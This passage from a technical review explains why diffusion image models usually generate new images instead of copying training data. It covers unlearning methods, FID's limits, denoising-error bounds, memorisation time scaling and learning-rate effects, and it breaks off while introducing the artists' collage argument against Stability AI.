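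After five rounds, the memorisation rate with optimised inputs was 0.02 on version 1.4 and 0.06 on version 2.0. The remaining failure on version 1.4 was attributed to a heavily duplicated image. The FID changed little, improving from 14.4 to 13.6 on version 1.4 and worsening from 15.2 to 16.0 on version 2.0. For template copies, the foreground matched a training image at a rate of 0.07, the same as for images that the model had never memorised.

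Other removal methods did much worse in the same test. SISS, which trains a model to forget individual images, left 39% of them recoverable. Two methods for erasing whole concepts left at least 97% recoverable. This is probably because they train against one prompt or a few versions of it, while many different inputs can trigger the image.

The number of images that can be recovered depends on how thorough the search is. Kowalczuk and colleagues recovered 29% of the images from the treated version 1.4 when they started from random embeddings and allowed 100 adjustments instead of 50. Some of these may be false alarms, because a search of that length, started from the captions, also reproduced 8% of images that the model had never memorised. Training against the stronger search reduced the rate to 5%. Developers therefore need to test a model with a stronger search than the one they trained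 it against.

Training a model to forget specific images also takes more computation than pruning and requires a list of the images to remove. Searches like those of Carlini and colleagues and Webster find only some of a model's memorised images, and the method cannot target the rest. Releasing a corrected model does not change copies of the original weights that people have already downloaded.

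## What it means to learn the distribution

Marion and Wu separate two properties that researchers often both call generalisation. Novelty means that the generated images are not copies of training images. Fidelity means that they look right and, taken together, match the true data distribution. A model generalises only if it has both. A program that outputs pure noise has perfect novelty but no fidelity, and one that returns its training images has high fidelity but no novelty.

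Other researchers ask how much a model depends on its particular training set. A model is independent of its training set if training it again on different images from the same source would give nearly the same result. Researchers can test this by training two models, but they cannot check fidelity to the data distribution directly because that distribution is unknown. Much of the evidence that diffusion models learn the distribution is therefore evidence of independence.

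### Why FID cannot separate copies from new images

The usual measure of fidelity, the FID, does not penalise copying, even when researchers compute it against test images left out of training. A program that only returns its training images scores about as well as a perfect model would against a test set as large as the training set, because the training images are a sample from the data distribution.

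Marion and Wu argue that comparing the FID against training images with the FID against test images also does little to detect memorisation. The square root of the FID obeys the triangle inequality, so a model's distance from the training images and its distance from the test images can differ by at most the distance between the two sets, which is small because both come from the same source. If the sets are 0.5 apart and the generated images are 5 from the training images, then the generated images are between 4.5 and 5.5 from the test images, whether they are new or copied. When Marion and Wu trained a model on a small part of CIFAR-10, the two scores stayed close together even as the model went from making new images to making copies.

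Copying can also distort comparisons between models. *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models* (2023) reports low FIDs for models trained on the fewest faces and suggests that copying may be the reason.

### Denoising error and the learned distribution

The denoising error has a firmer mathematical link to fidelity. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, state it as a bound:

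KL(true, model) ≤ ∫ [E(σ) − E*(σ)] / σ³ dσ

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of an image's true probability to its probability under the model. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same. On the right, E(σ) is the model's average squared denoising error at noise level σ on images from the true distribution, and E*(σ) is the smallest error any denoiser could achieve at that level. The integral runs over all noise levels.

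The bound follows from a 2021 result by Yang Song and colleagues, which bounds the divergence by the squared error of the score, weighted by σ. The score contains the denoiser's output divided by σ², so the squared error of the score is the denoiser's squared error divided by σ⁴. The weight σ reduces the divisor to σ³. The same excess error therefore counts 1,000 times as much at σ = 0.1 as at σ = 1.

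A simple case illustrates the bound. Suppose the data are single numbers from a Gaussian with variance 1, but the denoiser is the best one for variance 2. At σ = 1, the ideal denoiser multiplies the noisy value by 0.5, while the mismatched denoiser multiplies it by 0.67, which raises the average squared error from 0.5 to 0.556. The weighted excess error, added up over all noise levels, is 0.097, which equals the divergence between the two Gaussians.

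For photographs, nobody knows E*(σ), so a test error of 0.10 could be the best possible or far from it. Researchers therefore cannot calculate the bound, but they can measure one part of the excess error.

### Model variance and model bias

The excess error has two parts. Model variance is the part that changes with the training set, and model bias is the part that remains after averaging over many training sets. Suppose the best estimate of a pixel is 0.5, and four networks trained on different sets estimate 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5. Their average is 0.4, so the bias is −0.1 and its square is 0.01. The variance is 0.005. The squared bias and the variance add up to 0.015, which is the networks' average squared distance from the best estimate.

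Measuring the bias requires knowing the best estimate, but the variance can be measured by comparing networks. The average squared difference between the estimates of two independently trained networks is twice the variance, because any error they share cancels out. If all four networks had estimated 0.4, they would have agreed perfectly but all been wrong by 0.1.

Researchers can measure both the bias and the variance when one diffusion model learns from another, because they know the function the new model is meant to learn. *Understanding Generalization in Diffusion Distillation via Probability Flow Distance* (2025) did this with 65,536 training samples. As the networks became more complex, the bias fell and the variance rose, so the total error first fell and then rose.

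### Two networks trained on different faces

*The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (2023) found that different diffusion models trained on the same images produce similar pictures from the same starting noise. The shared training images could explain this, since two models that copied the same images might do the same.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues ruled out that explanation by training networks on different images. They trained pairs of U-Nets, each with 7.6 million parameters, on non-overlapping sets of 1 to 100,000 images from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They first reduced the photographs to 80 by 80 pixels and removed near-duplicates so that the same picture could not end up in both sets. To compare a pair, they started both networks from the same noise.

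When two networks were trained on separate sets of 1 to 100 images, each produced near-copies of images from its own set, so their outputs were unrelated. With 1,000 images per set, the samples resembled a training image but had distorted regions. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly the same face, which did not resemble the closest image in either set. At that size, the networks also denoised training and test images equally well at every noise level.

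The copying formula, by contrast, would produce two sets of samples with no image in common if it were given two training sets with no image in common, however large those sets were. The networks' agreement is strong evidence that they were not close to reproducing the formula. It also shows that 100,000 images were enough for a result that would otherwise require an astronomically large number, so the network's design and training must favour certain solutions over others. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trace this preference to wave-like patterns that follow the contours of the image.

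The result is not limited to faces or to one network. A much smaller network of a different design, with 700,000 parameters, also produced nearly identical samples after training on separate sets of 20,000 bedroom images, each 32 by 32 pixels. Larger images required larger training sets.

The agreement was not perfect. In one example, with two networks each trained on 100,000 faces, the samples developed similarly until about halfway through sampling and then became different faces.

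Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) extended the test from samples to probabilities. They modified a denoising network to output the logarithm of an image's probability, which an ordinary diffusion model does not provide. They report in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* that these estimates do not depend on which images the network was trained on.

### From agreement to the true distribution

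To conclude from this experiment that the networks learned the true distribution, one needs four claims:

1. Two networks trained on separate sets turn the same noise into almost the same new image.
2. The learned denoiser therefore hardly depends on the training set, so its variance is close to zero.
3. Its bias is also close to zero, so the denoiser that the networks share is nearly the best possible one.
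4. A denoiser that is nearly the best possible at every noise level gives a distribution close to the true one.

The bound establishes the last claim. The experiment supports the claim that the networks agree for small pictures, and near-zero variance mostly follows from that agreement. But both training sets came from CelebA, so "the true distribution" can only mean the distribution of pictures that CelebA's collectors would gather. The networks' agreement gives no information about faces the collectors would have left out.

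Agreement between two models does not imply low bias, because two programs that output their starting noise unchanged would also agree perfectly when given the same noise. Kadkhodaie and colleagues define generalisation as near-zero variance and acknowledge that this definition ignores bias. They argue that bias is low because the generated faces look good. This is reasonable evidence, but they note that good-looking images do not guarantee low bias.

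They also tested bias on artificial images for which theory gives the best possible performance. The error fell with the noise at nearly the best possible rate for images made of smooth regions with smooth borders, but not for pictures of a single disk. The disk pictures vary in only five ways: the disk's horizontal and vertical position, its size, its brightness and the background's brightness. At low noise, the best denoiser should remove all noise except along the five corresponding directions. A network trained on 100,000 such pictures also kept some noise along other directions, and the number of these directions grew as the noise fell.

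A test with scrambled faces shows more clearly how much the network's performance depends on the kind of image. Kadkhodaie and colleagues rearranged the pixels of 100,000 faces in the same way for every face. This loses no information, so an ideal denoiser could put the pixels back, remove the noise and scramble them again. The network did much worse on the scrambled faces than on ordinary ones. It therefore has low bias on photographs because it happens to suit them, and researchers have to check whether it suits each new kind of image.

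### Agreement from shared averages

Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, offer a less impressive explanation of the agreement. They trained a U-Net and a transformer on each of two separate sets of 30,000 small face images. All four networks produced similar faces from the same noise, so the agreement is less likely to come from a quirk of one architecture.

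They then replaced the networks with a formula that treats the images as samples from a single Gaussian. The formula uses only the average face and the covariance, which describes how pairs of pixels vary together. It produced images that resembled the networks' images. Formulas computed from the two halves of the data agreed with each other even more closely than the networks did, because two large random halves have almost the same mean and covariance. But a Gaussian is not the distribution of faces, so a model's output can be independent of the particular training images without matching the distribution they came from.

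It is less clear how much of the networks' agreement this explains. Samples closer to the Gaussian formula did agree more across the two halves, but the correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation. Wang and colleagues also split the data so that the two halves differed in mean or variance, and the networks then agreed much less. This is weak evidence for their explanation, because even perfect models of two different distributions would disagree.

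Their work also identifies an error that networks trained on equally small sets would tend to share. In a direction along which the images have variance λ, the Gaussian formula multiplies deviations from the average face by λ/(λ + σ²). With limited data, the formula behaves on average as if the noise variance σ² were a larger value, κ. If λ and σ² are both 0.01 and κ is 0.03, the factor falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Subtle variation, which carries fine detail, therefore shrinks most. Real networks trained on 3,000 faces showed the same effect, producing smooth faces close to the average one. The effect disappeared at about 30,000 faces.

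As the training sets grew, the networks' disagreement decreased mostly in the broad features of the images. In finer features, it stayed the same or increased.

### Realistic images in the wrong proportions

Fidelity requires a model to produce the right kinds of image and to produce each kind at the right rate. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *When Scores Learn Geometry*, show mathematically that the rates are much harder to learn. They assume that realistic images lie on a smooth surface within the space of all possible pictures. At low noise, the log probability of a noisy image x is approximately

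−(distance from x to the surface)² / 2σ² + log(probability of the nearest point on the surface)

plus terms that do not depend on how probability is spread over the surface. The noise level appears under the distance, so that term dominates as σ shrinks. If the distance is 0.1 and σ is 0.01, the distance term is −50. A kind of image that is twice as common as another changes the probability term by only 0.69. An error of 2% in the distance term would be larger than that.

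As the noise falls, samples still end up on the surface if the score's error is much smaller than 1/σ², which is 10,000 in this example. But the error has to shrink towards zero for the samples to have the right proportions. If it doesn't, Li and colleagues prove that the samples can follow any distribution on the surface. A face generator could then make only realistic faces but far too few old ones.

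This is a worst case, and the agreement between networks limits how far it applies. Two networks that turn every starting noise into the same image also produce each kind of image at the same rate, so the rates cannot be arbitrary, though both networks can have the same wrong rates.

*Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models* uses the difference between surface and proportions to define coverage, a weaker standard than learning the distribution. A model covers the data if it gives every small region of the surface at least a fixed fraction of its true probability. If that fraction is a tenth, the model can make some kinds of image up to ten times too rarely, but it can't miss any entirely. Suppose images vary in k = 10 ways, the surface has smoothness β = 8 (roughly, the number of times one can differentiate it), and there are N = 100,000 training images.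 Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the training images alone cover the surface down to regions of size N^(−1/k), or about 0.32, while a model with a fairly inaccurate score covers it down to regions of size N^(−β/4k), or 0.1. This explains how a model can make good new images without having learned the distribution.

There is some evidence that diffusion models get proportions wrong in practice. *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models* compares models trained on sets with balanced attributes, such as equal numbers of men and women. The generated faces were less balanced than the training data, by an amount that depended on the dataset and its size. With the smaller sets, this was partly because the models copied some faces more often than others.

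### Closer to the training images without copying them

Between copying and full independence, a model can make new images that still depend on the particular images it saw. Kaiser and Kollmann call this structural memorisation, which they define as a systematic difference in how a model treats training and unseen images, whether or not any sample is a copy. They measure it by the relative generalisation gap:

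G(σ) = (error on unseen images − error on training images) / error on training images

If the average squared error at some noise level is 0.10 on training images and 0.12 on unseen ones, G is 0.2. On CIFAR and ImageNet, the gap grew with longer training and larger networks, and shrank with more data. After long enough training, the error on unseen images started to rise while the error on training images kept falling. The gap also grew, especially at higher noise, when Kaiser and Kollmann retrained a model on CIFAR-10 with the images sorted into more and more classes.

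They also looked for the same tendency during sampling, where there is no correct image to measure an error against. At each step they compared the model's estimate of the finished image with the 20 most similar training images and the 20 most similar unseen images of the same class, using an image-recognition network to measure similarity. The estimates were more similar to the training images, and longer training and larger networks increased the difference. Similarity to the unseen images did not fall, and it rose with longer training, so the samples were becoming both more realistic and more tied to the training set.

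Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, show that this can begin while the test loss is still improving. They trained 15 networks on different sets of 1,024 greyscale CelebA faces at 32 by 32 pixels, and repeatedly compared samples made from the same noise. The samples from different networks grew more alike until they were almost identical, then diverged well before the test loss reached its minimum. Near that minimum, some samples had features that closely resembled those of the nearest training face. Throughout training, the ratio test for copies flagged on average fewer than one sample in 1,000.

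This adds the effect of training time to Kadkhodaie and colleagues' finding that networks trained on 1,000 faces produced distorted versions of training images. Garnier-Brun and colleagues' networks, trained on about as many faces, agreed early in training but later stopped agreeing.

We cannot tell from real photographs what an unbiased model would do, so Garnier-Brun and colleagues also generated artificial data for which they could compute the ideal denoiser exactly. The data were sequences of 16 symbols, built by repeatedly splitting one symbol into two according to fixed random rules. The patterns relating neighbouring symbols are therefore simple, while those relating distant symbols take more data to learn. A transformer learned the short-range patterns first, and two networks trained on different sequences learned them in the same way. When there was too little data to determine the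 longest-range patterns, each network approximated them from its own training sequences. This approximation still lowered the test loss, but it biased the samples towards the training data.

The loss allows this combination. Garnier-Brun and colleagues split it into one term for the distance from the ideal denoiser and another for favouring a particular clean sequence more than the noisy input justifies. On new sequences, this favouring helps as often as it hurts, so the second term averages to zero and does not affect the test loss. On training sequences, a network can favour the right answer every time, so training can reduce both terms at once.

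They confirmed the pull toward the training data by adding noise to a sequence and letting the network remove it. Early in training, the network recovered training sequences and new sequences equally well. At the minimum of the test loss, it recovered both better, but it recovered training sequences more often than new ones. The effect doesn't require a neural network, because a denoiser built from a formula that blurs the training sequences by an adjustable amount showed the same bias. The blur with the lowest test loss gave samples that were closer to the training data than new sequences would be.

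The biased phase was longer with 5,000 training sequences than with 12,000, and negligible with 70,000. Garnier-Brun and colleagues did not test large image models. They also did not test guidance, which they suspect could strengthen the bias by steering samples towards features the model learned from particular images.

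## Why trained networks usually stop short of copying

A denoiser that copies its training images has the lowest training loss, so something must keep trained networks from reaching that minimum. Researchers have proposed four explanations. The network may be too small to store its training set, training may end before copying begins, the learning rate may be too large for the network to settle on the copying solution, or the loss may turn small errors into plausible new images. These explanations are compatible, and the evidence for each comes from networks and datasets of different sizes.

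### Networks too small to store the data

A network can't copy training images it lacks the capacity to store. Buchanan and colleagues studied this limit on synthetic data drawn from a known mixture of Gaussians. Their model was also a mixture of Gaussians, so the number of Gaussians in it, M, measures its capacity exactly. The model can represent the true distribution when M equals the number of Gaussians in that distribution. It can also copy all the training data when M equals the number of training points, N, by placing a very narrow Gaussian on each point.

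Between these extremes, a model can either match the true clouds or place its M clouds on M of the N training points and denoise the rest badly. Buchanan and colleagues hypothesised that trained models end up with whichever option has the lower training loss. In high dimensions, matching the true clouds adds a loss proportional to 1/(r + 1), where r is the variance within a cloud divided by the variance of the noise. Copying M points adds C · (1 − M/N) in the same units, where C lies between 1 and 2. With r = 1.5 and C = 2, both options add 0.4 when M is 80% of N, and copying has the lower loss when M is larger.

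Trained models switched to copying at about 80%, and the theory predicted the switch to within one or two clouds. Buchanan and colleagues chose the weight of each noise level to fit the observed switches, so the theory did not produce the 80% figure by itself. But the same weights also worked for combinations of settings left out of the fit.

The copying of photographs that Gu and colleagues triggered with uninformative labels is hard to explain by network size alone. Each photograph had its own label, and each label added a short list of parameters to the network. That list could identify the photograph but was probably too short to store it. The unlabelled network therefore had room for many images that it did not copy.

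Developers can also restrict a network deliberately with weight decay, a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero. When Gu and colleagues trained on 1,000 images, a weight decay of 0.05 reduced the share of copies from 92% to 14%. Smaller settings had little effect, and developers usually train diffusion models without weight decay, so it does not explain why ordinary models make new images.

### Copying that begins late in training

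Bonnaire and colleagues showed that a network able to copy its training set can still generate new images for a long time during training. They trained U-Nets with 1 to 16 million parameters on sets of 128 to 32,768 CelebA faces, cropped to 32 by 32 pixels and converted to greyscale. Each run lasted between 2 and 11 million training steps. At 40 points in each run, they generated 10,000 images, computed the FID against unseen faces, and counted copies with the ratio test, which compares each image's distances to its two nearest training images.

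For a network with 4 million parameters, the FID reached its minimum after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. The memorisation time, the number of steps before copying began, was proportional to the number of training images. When Bonnaire and colleagues plotted the share of generated images that were copies against the number of steps per training image, the curves for training sets of different sizes coincided and began to rise at about 300 steps per image.

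| Training images | Copying begins after about | State of the images at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 38,000 steps | Still improving |
| 330 | 100,000 steps | Just reaching full quality |
| 1,024 | 310,000 steps | At full quality for 210,000 steps |
| 32,768 | 9.8 million steps | At full quality for 9.7 million steps |

With fewer than about 330 training images, a network of this kind starts copying before it can generate good faces. With more, there is a period of training when it generates good faces without copying, and this period lengthens as the training set grows. A run on 1,024 faces fits the table. It produced no copies after 190,000 steps, but 47% of its images were copies after 1.62 million steps. "Full quality" is relative to the size of the training set, since this run's FID was still a mediocre 35.

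Doubling the network's width, which roughly quadruples its parameters, halved both the time to good images and the memorisation time. The smallest training set with a safe window was therefore about the same for all three widths. Bonnaire and colleagues also expect a second threshold, beyond which a network cannot copy its training set however long it trains. With 32,768 faces, the test loss was still close to the training loss after 11 million steps. This could mean that copying had barely begun or that the network was near the second threshold.

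### Why repeated exposure is not the cause

The obvious explanation is that a network copies an image once it has seen it often enough. For sets of 512 or more images, each training step used 512 images, and copying began after 300 steps per image in the set. By then the network had seen each image about 150,000 times, whatever the size of the set.

Bonnaire and colleagues tested whether the number of times a network sees each image determines when it starts copying. They trained networks on sets of 128 to 512 faces, using the whole set at every step so that each image appeared once per step. The number of steps before copying began still grew in proportion to the size of the set. If exposure alone determined when copying began, it should have begun at the same step for every set. At 300 steps per training image, a network trained on 128 faces would see each one about 38,000 times before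 copying, and a network trained on 512 faces about 154,000 times.

Trained networks usually stop short of copying because each update is an average over training images. In a set of n images, each one contributes 1/n of the average loss, whether training uses it at every step with a small weight or occasionally with a large one. Doubling the set halves each image's influence, so the network needs twice as many steps to fit that image's individual details, but the features that all the images share keep their full weight.

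These shared features make up the part of the score that changes gradually from one picture to another and is nearly the same for any large sample of faces. The rest of the empirical optimum's score is specific to the training set. At low noise, the score in a small region around each training image points straight at that image. Neural networks learn functions that change gradually faster than they learn sharply varying ones, a tendency known as spectral bias.

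Bonnaire and colleagues worked this out exactly for a simplified network in which only the last layer learns. Its training splits into independent components, and each component's error shrinks as exp(−λτ), where τ is the training time and λ is the component's learning speed. The speeds fall into two groups. For the smooth components, λ does not depend on the number of training images, n, while for the slowest image-specific components it is proportional to 1/n.

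Suppose the smooth part has a time constant (1/λ) of 20,000 steps, and the image-specific part has one of 300 steps for each training image. After 100,000 steps, the error in the smooth part has fallen to 0.7% of its initial value. The network has learned 28% of the image-specific part if it trains on 1,000 images, but 3% if it trains on 10,000.

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, extended the argument to the broader class of kernel methods, which learn by comparing each input with the training inputs. They found that the minimum time such a method needs to learn the field around one training image is proportional to n/σ^ν, where σ is the noise level and ν is 1 or 2, depending on the type of network the method imitates. Halving the noise level therefore doubles or quadruples the minimum time, so the sharpest details of the copying formula take longest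 to learn. Unlike real networks, kernel methods do not change their internal features during training, but the same scaling held in small networks whose features did change.

### Larger networks and Stable Diffusion

Favero and colleagues also trained much larger networks, with about 500 million parameters, on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 photographs. The largest set contains about 50 million pixel values, so the networks had about ten parameters for every value to store. They still made new images before they started copying the training images. The memorisation time again grew in proportion to the size of the set, and the trend that Favero and colleagues fitted to sets of up to 2,048 images predicted the memorisation time for 16,384 images to within 12%.

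Stopping the run on 16,384 images just before copying began gave an FID of 5.4 and no copies. The FID, which Favero and colleagues computed against all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, worsened as the model began to copy. It could reflect the loss of variety in this case because the reference set was much larger than the training set.

They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 8,192 captioned web images for 262,144 steps. The loss on the training images and the loss on 1,024 held-out pairs both fell at first, then separated. With larger training sets, the split came later. At step 8,192, where Favero and colleagues would have stopped, the generated images were about as similar to their nearest training images as the training images were to one another. By the end, the average SSCD similarity had doubled, and some generated images were visible copies. This comparison used only 200 generated images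 at each point.

Gu and colleagues had found a similar effect of training set size when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on photographs. When the captions named the class of object, 47% of the generated images were copies after training on 400 images, compared with 0.2% after training on 2,000. When all images had the same caption, the shares were 22% and 0.06%.

The proportionality between dataset size and the training time before copying is thus much more consistent than its constant. Bonnaire and colleagues' networks started copying after 300 steps per image. Favero and colleagues' model for 16,384 images was already producing some copies by step 262,144, or 16 steps per image, and their fine-tuned Stable Diffusion had a stopping point of one step per image. The experiments differ in network size, optimiser, captions and starting point, so developers can't calculate a safe training time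 for a new model from the published constants. They could instead measure the constant on small subsets of their data and extrapolate, as Favero and colleagues did.

Stopping training early also doesn't help if there is too little data to learn from. Favero and colleagues trained a diffusion model on strings from an artificial grammar that takes roughly 4,000 examples to learn. With 256 training strings, the model produced grammatical strings only once it was copying. With 16,384, more than 85% of its strings were grammatical before copying began. A model stopped early on a small set of faces may similarly get local details right and the overall face wrong.

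### Learning rates too large for a narrow minimum

Wu, Marion and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a Big Step*, argue that training with ordinary learning rates can't settle on the copying solution. The learning rate, η, sets how far each update moves the weights. Near the bottom of a valley in the loss with curvature h, one update multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh. With η = 0.1 and h = 5, the factor is 0.5, and the network settles. With h = 30, the factor is −2, so each update lands on the other side of the valley, twice as far from the bottom. Gradient descent can therefore stay only in valleys with curvature below 2/η.

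The copying solution is a very narrow minimum of the training loss because the copying formula changes abruptly at low noise. In the earlier example with training values −1 and +1, the best denoiser is tanh(x/σ²), whose slope at zero is 1/σ², or 25 at σ = 0.2 and 100 at σ = 0.1. Wu and colleagues prove that, at low enough noise, gradient descent with a learning rate above some multiple of σ² can't settle arbitrarily close to the copying formula. The proof also works for updates computed without sampling error, so the effect comes from the size of the updates rather than the random choice of images.

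The theorem covers data with a single value per "image" and networks with two layers. It also does not rule out copying, because a network can deviate slightly from the formula and still produce near-copies. Bonnaire and colleagues kept the learning rate at 0.01 throughout, and nearly half of one network's images became copies. A large learning rate may limit how exactly a network copies, but it does not explain why the start of copying depends on the number of training images.

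### How the loss shapes the errors

Other research examines why a network that does not learn the copying formula exactly still makes good images. The network learns the gradient of the log density, so its errors tend to blur the log density rather than the density itself. In a 2025 result summarised by Marion and Wu, Farghly and colleagues found that this blurring adapts to the shape of the data.

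Suppose the training images are points spaced along a straight line. At low noise, the log density at height z above the line is −z²/2σ² plus a term that depends on the distance along the line to the nearest training point. Averaging the log density over neighbouring positions along the line evens out the second term, which fills the gaps between training points. Averaging it over positions above and below the line, with variance s², changes z² to z² + s². This adds only a constant, so the gradient is unchanged. Samples therefore still land on the line, including between the training points. Blurring the density itself would scatter samples off the line, which in photographs would look like static.

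The surface on which real images lie is curved, so the argument holds only while the blur is narrow compared with the curves. Minimising the loss also can't explain the blur, because the copying formula still has the lowest loss. A network with enough capacity and training time would sharpen its estimate until the gaps reappeared.

### Fitting the formula in some places only

Song, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models*, found that large models closely match the copying formula in the regions where they train, rather than missing it everywhere as the explanations so far have assumed. Random noise with d values and standard deviation σ has a length very close to σ√d, so the noisy versions of an image form a thin shell around it. For 3,072 values and σ = 2, the shell has a radius of 111, and nearly all noisy versions lie within about 3 of that distance. On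 a noise scale from 0 (a clean image) to 1 (pure noise), the shells of different ImageNet pictures hardly overlap below 0.8. Inside a shell, the copying formula points to the image at the centre.

Song and colleagues compared four sizes of SiT, a family of transformer models trained on ImageNet. Larger models were closer to the copying formula on noisy training images but further from it on the noisy images that occur during sampling. After a few steps, sampling leaves the shells where noisy training images lie and passes through regions where the model has had almost no training, so its output there depends on how it extrapolates.

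They also added noise to training images and used the largest model to remove it. At noise levels below 0.8, the model consistently returned the original image. Any good denoiser can nearly restore a lightly noised image it has never seen, so the recoveries from heavy noise are stronger evidence of memorisation.

This complicates the explanation based on training time. Bonnaire and colleagues' networks made new images because they had not yet learned the image-specific part of the score. Song and colleagues' largest model seems to have learned much of that part and still makes new images, because its samples rarely pass close enough to a training image. They also report that enlarging the region covered by training made models generalise worse, which would be surprising if only the accuracy of the fit mattered.

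### Four settings varied on CIFAR-10

Marion and Wu, who also worked on the learning-rate theorem, tested several of these predictions. They trained U-Nets on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 photographs and varied the number of parameters from 3 to 201 million, the batch size (the number of images per update) from 16 to 128, and the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.0004. They defined the memorisation time as the point where the test loss separates from the training loss. They counted a generated image as a copy if its SSCD similarity to a training image was above 0.6. They measured quality with the sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares generated and real images along many random directions in the output of an image-recognition network.

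| Increase in | Start of copying | Best quality before copying |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | Later, in proportion | Better |
| Network size | Sooner | Better |
| Batch size | Sooner, in proportion | Worse |
| Learning rate | Later than a proportional speed-up would give | Better |

A larger network and a smaller training set both make copying start earlier, but the larger network makes better images and the smaller set makes worse ones, so the ratio of network size to data can't be all that matters. The learning rate helped quality, as Wu and colleagues' theory suggests, but it did so during training, and the theorem describes only where training ends up.

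The batch-size result conflicts with the earlier experiments. Marion and Wu found that multiplying the batch size by eight divided the memorisation time by eight, so how often the network sees each image does seem to matter. Favero and colleagues found almost no difference between small batches and the full training set. Marion and Wu used Adam, an optimiser that divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. Small batches give noisier and therefore larger gradients, which could slow Adam down, though probably not by a factor of eight.

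Gu and colleagues' results suggest that exposure matters little. They raised the batch size from 128 to 896 and the learning rate in proportion, while keeping the number of passes through the data fixed, so the network was updated a seventh as many times. By Marion and Wu's rule, this is equivalent to training seven times as long. Yet with 2,000 training images, the share of generated images that were copies rose only from 57% to 62%. This is not decisive, because the share may already have been levelling off.

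In a run with 2,048 images, Marion and Wu also found that the distance between generated and real images fell, rose and fell again while the training loss was low, which no theory had predicted. This pattern is called double descent. In classifiers it usually appears as a gap between training and test results, but here the distances to training and test images rose and fell together, so overfitting can't explain it. Marion and Wu suspected that the network learns some noise levels before others, but splitting the loss by noise level showed no clear pattern. They did not see double descent in similar experiments on ImageNet, although they point out that it appears in Bonnaire and colleagues' FID curves for 1,024 faces.

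The cause is unknown. In practice, a developer who stops training when the FID first rises could stop before the model reaches its best quality and long before any copying.

### Is the question largely resolved?

Marion and Wu argue that researchers have largely resolved why large diffusion models do not memorise, and should now study what the models learn before copying begins. They reason that memorisation time grows in proportion to the size of the training set, that large models have so many training images that training ends long before this time, and that a model stopped this early generates new images.

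The proportional growth of memorisation time with the number of examples is the best-supported part of the estimate. Experiments found it with faces, CIFAR-10 photographs, text and artificial data, and *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) found that the memorisation time of transformers grew as the number of examples to the power 1.0 to 1.1. The experiments on images stop at 32,768 examples, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 trained on 160 million, about 5,000 times as many. But if the true power were 0.9, the estimate for 160 million images would be too high by a factor of only about 2.3, whereas the number of steps per image is uncertain by a factor of about 300.

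No one has trained a model of that size until it started copying generally, and Marion and Wu conjecture that this would take longer than any reasonable training run. The conjecture is plausible, since Stable Diffusion 1.4 would need 160 million steps even at one step per image. But early stopping may not be the main reason this model doesn't generally copy. For images with as many values as a Stable Diffusion latent, Buchanan and colleagues' threshold would be about 13,000 parameters per image, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 has fewer than six. Images can be compressed, so the threshold may be too high, but probably not by a factor of thousands. A model this small could not copy most of its training set however long it trained. The time-based explanation fits best where networks are large relative to their data, as in fine-tuning or training on small specialist collections.

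The weakest step in the argument is assuming that what holds for the average image holds for every image. Marion and Wu measure memorisation time as the point when the average loss on the whole training set separates from the test loss. Stable Diffusion 1.4 should have been far from its memorisation time, yet Carlini and colleagues extracted 107 training images from it, most of them heavily duplicated. The law suggests why duplication matters. If an image's influence on the network depends on its share of the training set, an image stored 1,000 times among 160 million has the same influence as one image among 160,000. At one step per image, copying would begin after 160,000 steps, fewer than Favero and colleagues used for fine-tuning. At 300 steps per image, it would begin after 48 million. Whether the law accounts for the extracted images therefore depends on the number of steps per image,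 which is poorly known.

Duplicates don't explain every case, as Imagen's three copied outliers and Gu and colleagues' labels show. *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* derives, for a simplified network, a safe window whose length per image depends on how varied each class of images is. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026), models trained on artificial sequences with no duplicates reproduced the most typical sequences first. Imagen's outliers suggest the opposite. The paper's definition of memorisation may partly explain its result. It counts a sequence as memorised as soon as it appears once in the output, and a model that has learned the rules is more likely to generate a typical sequence by chance.

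These cases limit how well early stopping works as a safeguard. A developer who tracks the average loss can tell when a model starts to overfit its training set as a whole, but copying a few images would hardly change that average. Even if each of the 107 extracted images had 1,000 copies in the training set, together they would make up less than 0.07% of it.

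## Whether new images are assembled from pieces of old ones

An image that matches no training image as a whole could still be a patchwork of parts from many. In January 2023 three artists, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, sued Stable Diffusion's developer Stability AI, the image service Midjourney and the art site DeviantArt, arguing that everything Stable Diffusion generates is such a patchwork. In their complaint, included in Justia's *Getty Images (US), Inc. v. Stability AI, Inc* (2023), they call the model a "21st-century collage tool". That October a judge dismissed all but one claim and let the artists amend the rest, according to Law360's *Andersen et al v. Stability AI Ltd. et al* (2023).

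### The collage argument

The artists argue that, for each training image, a diffusion model finds and stores the sequence of denoising steps that rebuilds it. On this account, a trained model is a compressed archive, like a folder of JPEG files that have lost some fine detail, and sampling retrieves images from it. Given the prompt "a dog wearing a baseball cap while eating ice cream", the program would pick out stored images whose captions contain those words and blend them. Because no other visual information enters the system, they argue, every output must be a mixture of the stored copies. Matthew Butterick, a programmer and lawyer who helped to bring the suit, put the same case to general readers in *We've filed a lawsuit challenging Stable Diffusion*.

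The artists accept that an output is unlikely to match any particular training image closely, and they attribute this to the blending. Low rates of copying are therefore not enough to refute their argument.

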